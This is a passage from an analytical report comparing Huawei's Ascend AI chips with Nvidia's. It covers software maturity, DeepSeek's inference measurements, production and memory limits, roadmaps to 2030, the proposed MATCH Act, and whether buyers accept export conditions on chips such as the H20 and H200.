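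McMahon collected complaints from people who had used CANN in 2024 and early 2025. An intern who trained models on an older Ascend chip called it "a road full of pitfalls" and said solutions to its bugs were hard to find online. One reader of the intern's post thought CANN would not be mature and easy to use until 2027. Huawei sent its own engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other customers to help them move their code.

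Such help was not always enough. DeepSeek failed to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia. A ratio like 3.4 doesn't describe the lead when the alternative chip cannot finish the job. A buyer in that position would accept almost any condition on the chip that can.

There have since been claims that another Chinese developer, Zhipu, trained its GLM-5 model on Huawei chips alone. If so, the problems that stopped R2 were not permanent. But Zhipu could still have needed many more chips, or much more time, than it would have with Nvidia's. Other evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese developers do not yet normally train on Huawei's chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported in September that leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia for training. In December, Deutsche Bank's analysts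 wrote that large-scale training still needed advanced foreign chips, according to UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*.

The software gap has narrowed much more for running finished models. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tested the software for several makers' chips when DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. Only Nvidia's and Huawei's worked properly on the first day; for DeepSeek's previous major models, only Nvidia's had. On AMD's MI355X, V4 at first produced one or two tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a second for each user, which was too slow to use. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times faster. Good engineers can evidently close a software gap on a single model quickly when they concentrate on it. But Nvidia's software was improving too, and the B200's output per megawatt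 rose by about two-thirds in six weeks.

Analysts disagree about how far Huawei's software is behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI judged in September 2026 that CANN was still years behind CUDA. A month later, Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expected DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027. In between, DeepSeek had released versions of its own programming tools for Ascend chips, which may explain part of the difference. The two judgements may also apply to different customers, since DeepSeek has exceptional engineers and close help from Huawei, and an ordinary company has neither. To help such companies, Huawei built hardware support for CUDA's way of running programs into the 950, and Wccftech reports that this made Chinese technology firms more interested in the 950PR.

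### What DeepSeek measured

The best test of hardware, systems and software together comes from DeepSeek. On 1 December 2026, it published data comparing Ascend 950DTs that were serving real users of its V4.1 Flash model with an unnamed rival chip, which UDN and others take to be one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, the average prompt was about 98,000 tokens. The typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the Ascend to start answering and 205 for the rival. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each Ascend earned about 37% as much per hour as the rival.

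In CFi.CN's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), the Ascend processed prompts at 33% of the rival's rate and generated answers at 42%, but when few people were using the service, a single user got answers at 94% of the rival's speed. The gap also depended heavily on the number of users in TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, where it was 7% with 8 users and 64% with 256. Operators make money by keeping their chips busy, so the figures for heavy use matter most to a buyer.

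Epoch AI had expected Huawei's immature software to make the real gap wider than the specifications suggest, but it turned out narrower than the gap in rated arithmetic speed. TMTPost puts the Ascend 950DT's rated speed at about 18% of Blackwell's, yet the Ascend earned 37% as much. Bandwidth probably explains most of this difference, because the 950DT has half of Blackwell's. Some of that bandwidth still seems to have gone unused, since the 950DT generated answers at 42% of Blackwell's rate rather than 50%.

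At Epoch AI's assumed prices, a buyer could get two 950DTs for the price of one Nvidia chip. If each earns 37% as much as the Nvidia chip, the pair would earn 74% as much, so L is about 1.35 and the largest tolerable burden is 26%. That limit would be 16% for writing answers alone and 34% for processing prompts. The Nvidia chip in the comparison may have been an older Blackwell that costs less than the B300's $40,000, which would make Nvidia's lead per dollar larger. For a company that serves models to the public, these figures are probably a better guide than the 70% that follows from FP4 speed.

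They may also make Huawei look better than it is. DeepSeek published only about two hours of data and had adapted the model and its software to these chips. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* points out that DeepSeek withheld some of its production software, including the part that stores and reuses earlier results, so other companies could not easily repeat the performance. It also puts the Ascend's rate for writing answers at about 30% of Blackwell's, rather than 42%, when both respond equally fast to each user. At the same assumed prices, that would raise the ceiling for this work from 16% to 40%. Lianhe Zaobao adds that DeepSeek did not say what it paid for its chips or their electricity, so outsiders cannot calculate the true cost of either system. Deutsche Bank's analysts think DeepSeek may pay Huawei less than other customers do.

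### Total output

Nvidia's lead is largest in total output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are weaker, so the gap is wider in H100-equivalents, at about 0.88 million against 23 million. By that measure, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

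Epoch AI reached the Huawei figure by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

The top row comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The smuggling estimates are much less certain. Two distributors of Samsung memory had unusually high revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that the excess came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result "highly speculative", but the total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. IFP separately estimated that China's output in 2026 would be 1% to 2% of America's, which is somewhat lower.

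H100-equivalents do not account for memory or software, but no plausible correction for them would close a gap of about 25 to 1. Buyers cannot get as many Ascends as they want at any price. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2026.

Buyers outside China have even less access. Huawei said in September that it could not meet demand at home and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, though it sells small numbers of chips to some countries. The first computing cluster built with 950DTs opened in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It is meant for foreign customers, but it is in southern China, so they rent its computing power rather than buy the chips. Because of this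 shortage, a data-centre company in Malaysia or the Gulf could have good reason to accept conditions on a B300 even for bandwidth-bound work, where the 950DT is equally good value.

### The chip a buyer may lawfully buy

All the comparisons so far assume that the buyer can get a B300, which Chinese companies cannot legally obtain. The best Nvidia chips that the US government has allowed them are the H20 and later the H200, which have a much smaller lead or none.

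Morgan Stanley found that Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 produce 50% to 150% more tokens per second than the H20, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*. If the H20 is the governed chip, L is between 0.4 and 0.67 per chip. A buyer would have turned down the H20 even without conditions, unless it was considerably cheaper. Huawei claims a larger advantage, 2.87 times, for its 950PR card, but TechRadar considers that figure hard to verify because it uses FP4, which the H20 does not support.

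The H200 is a closer match. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* cites analysts who consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to it "by some measures", but IFP expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. The specifications offer support for both views. The H200 is twice as fast as the 950DT in FP8, but the 950DT makes up the difference if the customer can use FP4, which the H200 lacks. The H200 has only 1.2 times the 950DT's memory bandwidth (4.8 terabytes a second against 4), and the 950DT has slightly more memory. If the two chips cost the same before the US government's fee, and the fee raised the H200's price by 25%, the H200 would lose its lead in bandwidth per dollar.

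Smaller Chinese chipmakers also claim to have passed the H200. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX found its Tiangai 300 faster than the H200 on selected metrics. The company published these benchmarks itself, so they are weak evidence of how the chip performs on other tasks.

How much a Chinese buyer loses by having an H200 instead of a Blackwell chip is also in dispute. IFP estimated that the two were near parity for some work once price was taken into account, and it criticised Nvidia's advertised thirtyfold advantage for comparing Blackwell at its best with the older generation at its worst. More recent tests by SemiAnalysis found that the B200 did up to 2.95 times as much work per dollar as the H200 on two versions of Kimi, a large Chinese model. The H200's generation could hardly run the newest version at all. If Blackwell's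 measured lead over the 950DT is only about 1.35 per dollar, the H200 may well be worse value than the 950DT for running large new models. (These tests used different models and prices, so the comparison is rough.)

Chinese buyers would therefore have had little reason to accept conditions on an H20, and only a moderate reason to accept them on an H200, mainly for training. To gain more leverage, the United States would have to offer a better chip.

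### AMD and Google

Buyers allowed to purchase any Western chip can also choose between Western suppliers. In a SemiAnalysis test on Kimi, one Nvidia B300 produced 7.5 times as many tokens per second as one AMD MI325X, an older chip. The B300 was 6.6 times better per megawatt but only 3.6 times better per dollar. On the latest version of Kimi, AMD's newer MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 rack on performance per dollar over part of the range of speeds SemiAnalysis tested.

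Google's chips may be better value still. In Epoch AI's data on chip prices, Google's TPU v6e provides the most computing power per dollar. Nvidia's chips provide less per dollar than some specialised rivals, partly because Nvidia has a relatively high profit margin. Nvidia's lead over Huawei would therefore provide little leverage over a buyer whose work runs well on AMD's or Google's chips, unless AMD and Google adopted the governance features too.

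## How fast could the gap close?

Huawei's chips will probably move closer to Nvidia's during 2027, at least in their specifications. Epoch AI nevertheless expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030 and to produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's total computing power. Both forecasts can be right because the performance ratio between the companies' chips, the number of years Huawei lags and the gap in total computing power can move in different directions.

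### Ratio, lag and output

The performance ratio is how many times faster the better chip is, and adjusting it for price gives L. If Nvidia's chips become g times faster each year and Huawei is n years behind, the ratio is g to the power n. Nvidia's FP8 performance rises from 1.98 petaFLOPS with the H100 in 2022 to 17.5 with Rubin in 2026. That is 8.8 times in four years, or about 72% a year, so at this pace a company four years behind faces a ratio of 8.8. If Nvidia's progress slowed to 30% a year, the same lag would eventually produce a ratio of only 2.9. Western suppliers would then lose bargaining power even though Huawei's lag had not changed.

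The output of ungoverned chips matters because buyers will tolerate a greater burden on governed chips when ungoverned ones are scarce. The most a buyer would tolerate is 1 − s/L, where s is the share of its budget that it could spend on ungoverned chips. DeepSeek's measurements suggested an L of about 1.35. At that value, a buyer who could spend only a tenth of its budget on Ascends would tolerate a burden of up to 93%, compared with 26% if it could spend its whole budget on them.

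### Transistor density

"7 nm" and "5 nm" are names for generations of chipmaking processes, and a smaller number means denser transistors. TSMC's densest processes rely on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, whose short wavelength can print very fine lines in one exposure. SMIC has only deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so to print similar lines it has to split the pattern for a single layer across several exposures and align them almost perfectly. Each extra exposure slows production, raises costs and adds another chance of error.

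SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Rubin. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm this decade. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm process by 2029, so its density advantage should stay at about two to one.

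### Die size, yield and packaging

A chipmaker that cannot make its transistors denser can still raise performance by using more silicon. The B300's two logic dies are each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 850 square millimetres. The Ascend 950's two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. This difference in area accounts for a factor of about 2.1 in the B300's 6.75-fold lead. The rest comes from denser transistors, better circuits, higher clock speeds and more power.

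Huawei keeps its dies small because of defects, which fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer. The share of dies without any defect, the yield, therefore drops exponentially with their area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. The same density of defects would give these yields for larger dies:

| Die area (square millimetres) | Example | Yield |
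|---|---|---|
| 137 | Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip | 70% (assumed) |
| 400 | Ascend 950 die | 35% |
| 665 | Ascend 910C die | 18% |
| 800 | close to the largest printable die | 12% |

By this calculation, the 950's smaller dies double the share of silicon that Huawei can use. Real yields may be higher, since AI chip makers can often switch off a faulty section and sell the rest. But SMIC's reported yields for 7 nm chips were below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

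Huawei can also put more dies in each package. It plans to increase FP8 speed by a factor of 3.6 between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028. If N+4 provides a factor of 1.2, the remaining factor of 3 has to come from more silicon or better circuits. With more silicon alone, each package would need about 2,400 square millimetres of logic, more than Blackwell has. Failures are more expensive in larger packages, because one bad connection can ruin all the dies and memory inside. TSMC is also enlarging its packages, from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so Nvidia can use the same method with denser dies.

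### Memory

According to Epoch AI, HBM supply is the main limit on Huawei's production in the near term. Tom's Hardware puts more weight on SMIC's struggle to expand its production of 7 nm and 6 nm chips. If SMIC is the tighter limit, Epoch AI's estimates of what Huawei can make from Chinese memory are too high.

Huawei has so far depended heavily on foreign memory. In the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect, Chinese firms bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of Samsung's HBM. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Huawei will then have to rely on Chinese-made HBM, smuggled HBM, and slower kinds of memory.

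CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is expanding quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's monthly HBM wafer starts will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but only 65% in 2028, because Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers want it too. XMC, a smaller company, adds about a tenth as much. Epoch AI also treats SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. Together, these two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

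The table shows how many times more Nvidia has than Huawei would have with Chinese HBM alone, in Epoch AI's median estimates.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. China makes up much of its memory shortage by 2028, but Nvidia's chips by then deliver so much more computing power per gigabyte that the gap in total computing power only halves.

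A better Ascend chip does not necessarily increase Huawei's total computing power. Epoch AI thinks most 950DTs made in 2026 will have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the advertised 144, because CXMT can probably mass-produce only shorter memory stacks. Their successor, the 960DT, has 288 gigabytes, three times as much as the 96-gigabyte version, but does only twice as much arithmetic. While memory remains the limit, switching to the 960DT would therefore reduce Huawei's total computing power by about a third, even though it would narrow the performance gap per chip.

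Huawei can get around the shortage by using slower memory, as it did in the 950PR. Epoch AI estimates that this chip will account for more than 40% of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026. Its successor, the 960PR, has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, which suggests that Huawei plans to use cheaper memory again. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output will stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, but that forecast excludes all chips of this kind. If Huawei made 750,000 units of the 960PR in 2028, as many as it planned for the 950PR in 2026, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents to the roughly one million that Chinese HBM allows. Huawei's output would then be closer to 2% of Nvidia's.

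### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan for getting around SMIC's limits is to stack one logic die on top of another and divide the circuits between them, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors are no smaller, but twice as many can fit in the same area. Some signals can also take a short vertical path instead of crossing a die, which saves power and lets the chip run faster.

The two layers need far more connections than the solder bumps between HBM layers can provide. Huawei therefore relies on hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads on the two dies directly. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, and most of the machines for bonding two layers fall outside American export controls.

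Huawei is trying the technique first on its Kirin phone chips. It says the 2026 Kirin has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and runs 13% faster. The power and speed figures come from different voltage settings, so a phone cannot have both gains at once.

Epoch AI does not expect a folded Ascend until the 990, in 2030. Yield is one obstacle. With the defect rate in the table above, two phone dies picked at random would both work 49% of the time, but two 800-square-millimetre dies would both work less than 2% of the time. Testing the dies before bonding them can avoid much of the loss from pairing large dies, but the manufacturer still has to discard most of them, and the bonding can also fail. Heat is another obstacle, since a phone chip draws about 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds. Phones also sell in the tens of millions, which gives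 Huawei a lot of practice before it attempts a larger chip.

Huawei's targets for the Kirin rise from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jump to 400 million in 2031, about the density of a 1.4 nm process. Two layers of SMIC's current transistors could reach only about 310 million, so Huawei would need a third layer, denser circuits, or both. Export controls cover some of the tools for connecting more than two layers.

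Nvidia will probably stack logic dies before Huawei does. Its Feynman generation, which it expects to ship in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made with TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI puts their combined density at more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for an unstacked Ascend on N+4. Nvidia's density advantage would then grow from about twofold to nearly fourfold, two years before the first stacked Ascend.

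### How the forecasts compare

Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 is deliberately generous to China. It assumes that by the end of that year Chinese firms start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some analysts expect a total of 1.4 million memory wafers a month. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Nvidia's output will presumably have grown by 2030, so Huawei's output that year should be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's.

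A small share could still matter to buyers. Even 12 million H100-equivalents is half of what Nvidia is producing in 2026 and about 14 times Huawei's output. If China did not need them all, foreign buyers could order Ascends in quantities that are impossible today. But demand in China is growing too, and McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that it is growing exponentially while Chinese production has grown only linearly. He estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold each year since 2018.

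In December 2025, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast that Nvidia's lead per chip would grow from five times to seventeen times by late 2027. He calculated that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. If Huawei made half as many, its output would be 1% of Nvidia's by 2027.

These results are close to Epoch AI's, but the two forecasts are only partly independent. Both take the speed of future chips from the companies' published roadmaps, so an error in the roadmaps would affect both. Their production estimates are more independent, because McGuire started from published estimates of Huawei's production and doubled them in one scenario, whereas Epoch AI estimated production from the supply of memory. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 falls midway between McGuire's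 two scenarios. McGuire had a policy to defend, as he wrote that Huawei's weakness showed that export controls were working.

Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, gave China more credit. They found that the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025, based on the 16-bit speeds of Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's 910C. The memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by 24% a year since 2017, compared with 13% for chips from elsewhere. In 2022 a Chinese company, Biren, announced a chip with a slightly higher 16-bit speed than the H100.

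Biren's chip also shows why this trend may not continue. Biren designed it for TSMC's factories, but it never sold in quantity because export controls cut off the supply. TSMC also made many of the logic dies in Huawei's 910B and 910C, apparently without knowing they were for Huawei. Chinese designers narrowed the gap partly with Taiwanese manufacturing, and they now have to rely on SMIC. Blablová and Rahman thought China might match Western memory bandwidth as early as the next generation of chips, though they warned that controls on HBM could prevent it. China has not matched it so far. They still concluded, much like the later forecasts, that China would remain at least one generation behind and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade.

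### Huawei's faster roadmap

In mid-September 2026, Huawei changed the plans these forecasts are based on. TrendForce had described the original schedule, in which the Ascend 960 was due in the last quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* reports that the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027. The 960PR is due in the third quarter, with twice the FP4 speed Huawei had announced for the 960.

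The table compares the new roadmap with Rubin, which has 17.5 petaFLOPS in FP8, 35 petaFLOPS in FP4 and 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Huawei describes its figures for the 980 as preliminary.

| Ascend chip | Due | FP8 / FP4 speed (petaFLOPS) | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Rubin's lead in FP8 | Rubin's lead in FP4 | Rubin's lead in bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | late 2026 | 1 / 2 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
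| 960DT | early 2027 | 2 / 4 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 / 8 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 / 14 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 / 28 | 38.4 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

Epoch AI's forecast of a 17.5-fold gap in 2027 compares Rubin with the 950. If Huawei keeps to its new schedule, the gap will fall to 8.8-fold in early 2027 and, in FP4, to 4.4-fold in the third quarter. McGuire's forecast of a 17-fold gap in late 2027 would also be too high. He also expected no Huawei chip to surpass the H200 before the end of 2027, but the 960DT would match the H200's dense FP8 speed and have twice its bandwidth in the first quarter of that year.

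Part of the improvement comes from a change of format. The 960PR is twice as fast as the 960DT in FP4 but no faster in FP8. The effect is clearer in the 970, for which Huawei originally planned 4 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 8 in FP4, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. It now plans 3.6 and 14, which is 10% less in FP8 and 75% more in FP4. Customers get the gain only if their models work well at FP4's lower precision. Nvidia also quotes a higher FP4 speed of 50 petaFLOPS for running models on Rubin, which would make it 6.3 times as fast as the 960PR instead of 4.4 times.

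The lag also depends on the number format. In FP4, the 970 would slightly exceed the B300's 13.5 petaFLOPS in 2028, about three years after the B300 came out. In FP8, the 970 would fall short of the B300's 5 petaFLOPS, which Huawei would not reach until the 980 in 2029, four years after the B300. In their 24 September summary of Epoch AI's report, Somala and Bye accounted for the new roadmap by raising Huawei's planned gain over two generations from the full report's fourfold to sevenfold, but they still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030. That estimate fits the FP8 figures, which have hardly changed except for the 960DT's earlier date, but it may slightly overstate the lag in FP4.

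Huawei's new roadmap would lower Epoch AI's optimistic forecast for 2030 by about 10%. The forecast assumed that Huawei's 980 would have 384 gigabytes of memory and reach 16 petaFLOPS in FP4, which would normally mean 8 in FP8. Huawei now plans the same amount of memory and 7.2 petaFLOPS in FP8. The forecast falls because H100-equivalents are based on FP8 speed. A count based on FP4 speed would raise it by 75%.

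The narrower ratio in 2027 could reduce leverage a good deal. Nobody has published prices for Rubin or the 960s. If each Ascend costs half as much as a Rubin, as Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT and the B300, Rubin's lead in FP4 arithmetic per dollar would fall from 8.8 against the 950DT to 2.2 against the 960PR, and the largest tolerable burden would fall from 89% to 54%. These figures apply only to work that needs little bandwidth. For work limited by bandwidth, the 960DT is the stronger rival, and at half of Rubin's price it would reduce L to about 1.15 and the tolerable burden to 13%. Both calculations assume that the buyer can get as many Ascends as it wants, which is unlikely in 2027.

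After that, Nvidia's lead could grow again. The 970 will compete with Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to be one to two times as fast as Rubin in FP4. Rubin Ultra would be 2.5 to 5 times as fast as the 970. Feynman should be much faster, though Nvidia has not published its speed.

### What could make the forecasts wrong

Huawei may not deliver what it has announced. It has kept to its dates fairly well, and the 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, as planned. But the first 950PR card fell 22% short of the chip's rated FP4 speed, and Tom's Hardware notes that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD Huawei showed in July 2026 had only 1,024 chips, an eighth of the advertised maximum. If the 960PR fell short by the same percentage as the 950PR card, Rubin's FP4 lead would be 5.6x instead of 4.4x.

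Nvidia may be late too. The larger Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly slipped to 2028, which leaves the ordinary Rubin as Nvidia's best chip through 2027 and gives Huawei time to narrow the performance gap. Even Nvidia cannot get all the memory it wants. It first planned a terabyte for each Rubin Ultra and has since considered as little as 192 gigabytes. If Feynman slipped to 2029, Huawei's 970 would compete with Rubin Ultra rather than Feynman for another year.

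Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could raise Huawei's output, but it would take an enormous amount to close much of the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could sell it, which Epoch AI calls implausible, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still 11% of Nvidia's. That much HBM would cost more than $40 billion at a low estimate of the price. Smuggling on a smaller scale could matter more to one large customer than to the overall comparison.

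A working Chinese EUV machine would remove the limit on transistor density, but Epoch AI does not expect one to make a difference until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Even if the government met the 2028 target, China would still have to build the machines in quantity and SMIC would have to learn to use them, so EUV is a larger risk to forecasts for the 2030s than for this decade.

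Better software could narrow the gap in practice without any change to the chips. Epoch AI describes how Nvidia's customers find weak points by pushing its hardware to the limit, which helps Nvidia improve CUDA and its next designs. Huawei could benefit in the same way as more Chinese developers use Ascends, and it expects many of them to start training models on the 950DT in 2027. Chinese developers publish more of their work than most Western ones, which might speed this up. If Huawei's software improves this way, L will fall faster than the roadmaps imply.

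### The MATCH Act

New American controls could slow Huawei down. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban sales to any customer in China of advanced immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses to make its 7 nm chips. China has no domestic equivalent that can produce chips in volume. The bill would also deny by default any licence to supply tools, spare parts or technical support to factories belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong or Huawei. An amendment removed a similar nationwide ban on cryogenic etching tools.

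The bill's sponsors hope that naming companies and covering their affiliates will close a loophole. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that they worry Chinese firms buy equipment for older factories and later move it to more advanced ones. McGuire called the bill "critical to protecting U.S. and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking".

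The MATCH Act's rules on servicing may have the quickest effect. American toolmakers already cannot service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan still can. The bill would give their governments 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign products that contain American technology. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, think the bill could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level and make existing machines almost impossible to maintain, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. Their forecast depends on the Netherlands and Japan cooperating, or on the United States forcing them to.

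The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill. These appear to be the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it can still change this one's contents.

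If the MATCH Act held CXMT's HBM production at its late-2026 level, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM in 2028 would be about half of what Epoch AI expects, according to a rough calculation from the wafer figures. That output would equal 0.5% of Nvidia's instead of 1%, a negligible difference for Nvidia. The effect on 2030 would be much larger, because the forecast of 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents requires an 18-fold expansion of Chinese HBM production. That expansion would be very difficult without new machines and regular servicing, and foreign buyers would have to wait longer for Ascends in large numbers.

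## Have buyers accepted conditions in exchange for faster chips?

Chinese companies were willing to buy Nvidia's H200 under American conditions, but their government kept most of the chips out. Outside China, Nvidia has begun requiring cloud companies to run software that reports where their chips are. It extended the requirement to all foreign neoclouds only on 30 November 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how many will comply.

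### The H20

In 2025, the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. In May, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported plans for a law to verify the location of AI chips after their sale. This gave China's internet regulator a reason to question Nvidia about back doors in the H20, which it did in July. Nvidia denied that there were any, but the Chinese authorities then advised companies against buying the chip. By the end of the year, ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* referred to a Chinese ban on the H20.

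Nobody has shown that an outsider could track an H20 or switch it off. The regulator was reacting to what the H20 or later chips might contain. Such fears still add to the governance burden, b, so a proposal in Congress may have raised b for the H20 even though the proposal did not cover that chip.

The H20 was also a weak chip. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes the H200 as roughly six times more powerful. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the H20 is about a sixth of one. Huawei's Ascend 910C, at about 0.8 H100-equivalents, is nearly five times as powerful as the H20. The H20's fast memory and Nvidia software made it useful for running models, but China gave up little raw computing power by refusing it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a much better chip.

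### The conditions on the H200

In early December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that Nvidia could not "degrade the chips that we sell to China" because "they won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Days later, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200.

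The Commerce Department published its conditions in January 2026. The left column of the table follows the summary by Financial Express (2026), and the right column gives the likely effect on a Chinese buyer.

| Condition | Likely effect on the buyer |
|---|---|
| Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers | Longer waits |
| Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers | Limited supply |
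| Buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening | Paperwork and disclosure |
| A third party must test the chips in the United States | Delay, and some fear of tampering |
| The chips face a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China | A higher price, if Nvidia passes the tariff on |

If Nvidia passed the whole 25% tariff on to buyers, a dollar would buy 1/1.25, or 80%, as much work, so the burden would be 20%. The other costs are harder to estimate but seem moderate for a large company.

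The H200 was governed only through these terms of sale, none of which required the chip to report its location or to have a licence in order to run. Its sales can show whether Chinese buyers would put up with American paperwork, price increases and limits on quantity, but they are little evidence of whether those buyers would accept a chip that an American company could locate.

### What the companies wanted and what Beijing allowed

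The companies ordered far more than the government approved. The first two figures in the table come from ServerNews, and the rest from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Both outlets relayed Reuters reports based on unnamed sources.

| | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders, December 2025 | more than 2 million |
| Nvidia's stock, December 2025 | about 700,000 |
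| Total imports that Beijing might approve, July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
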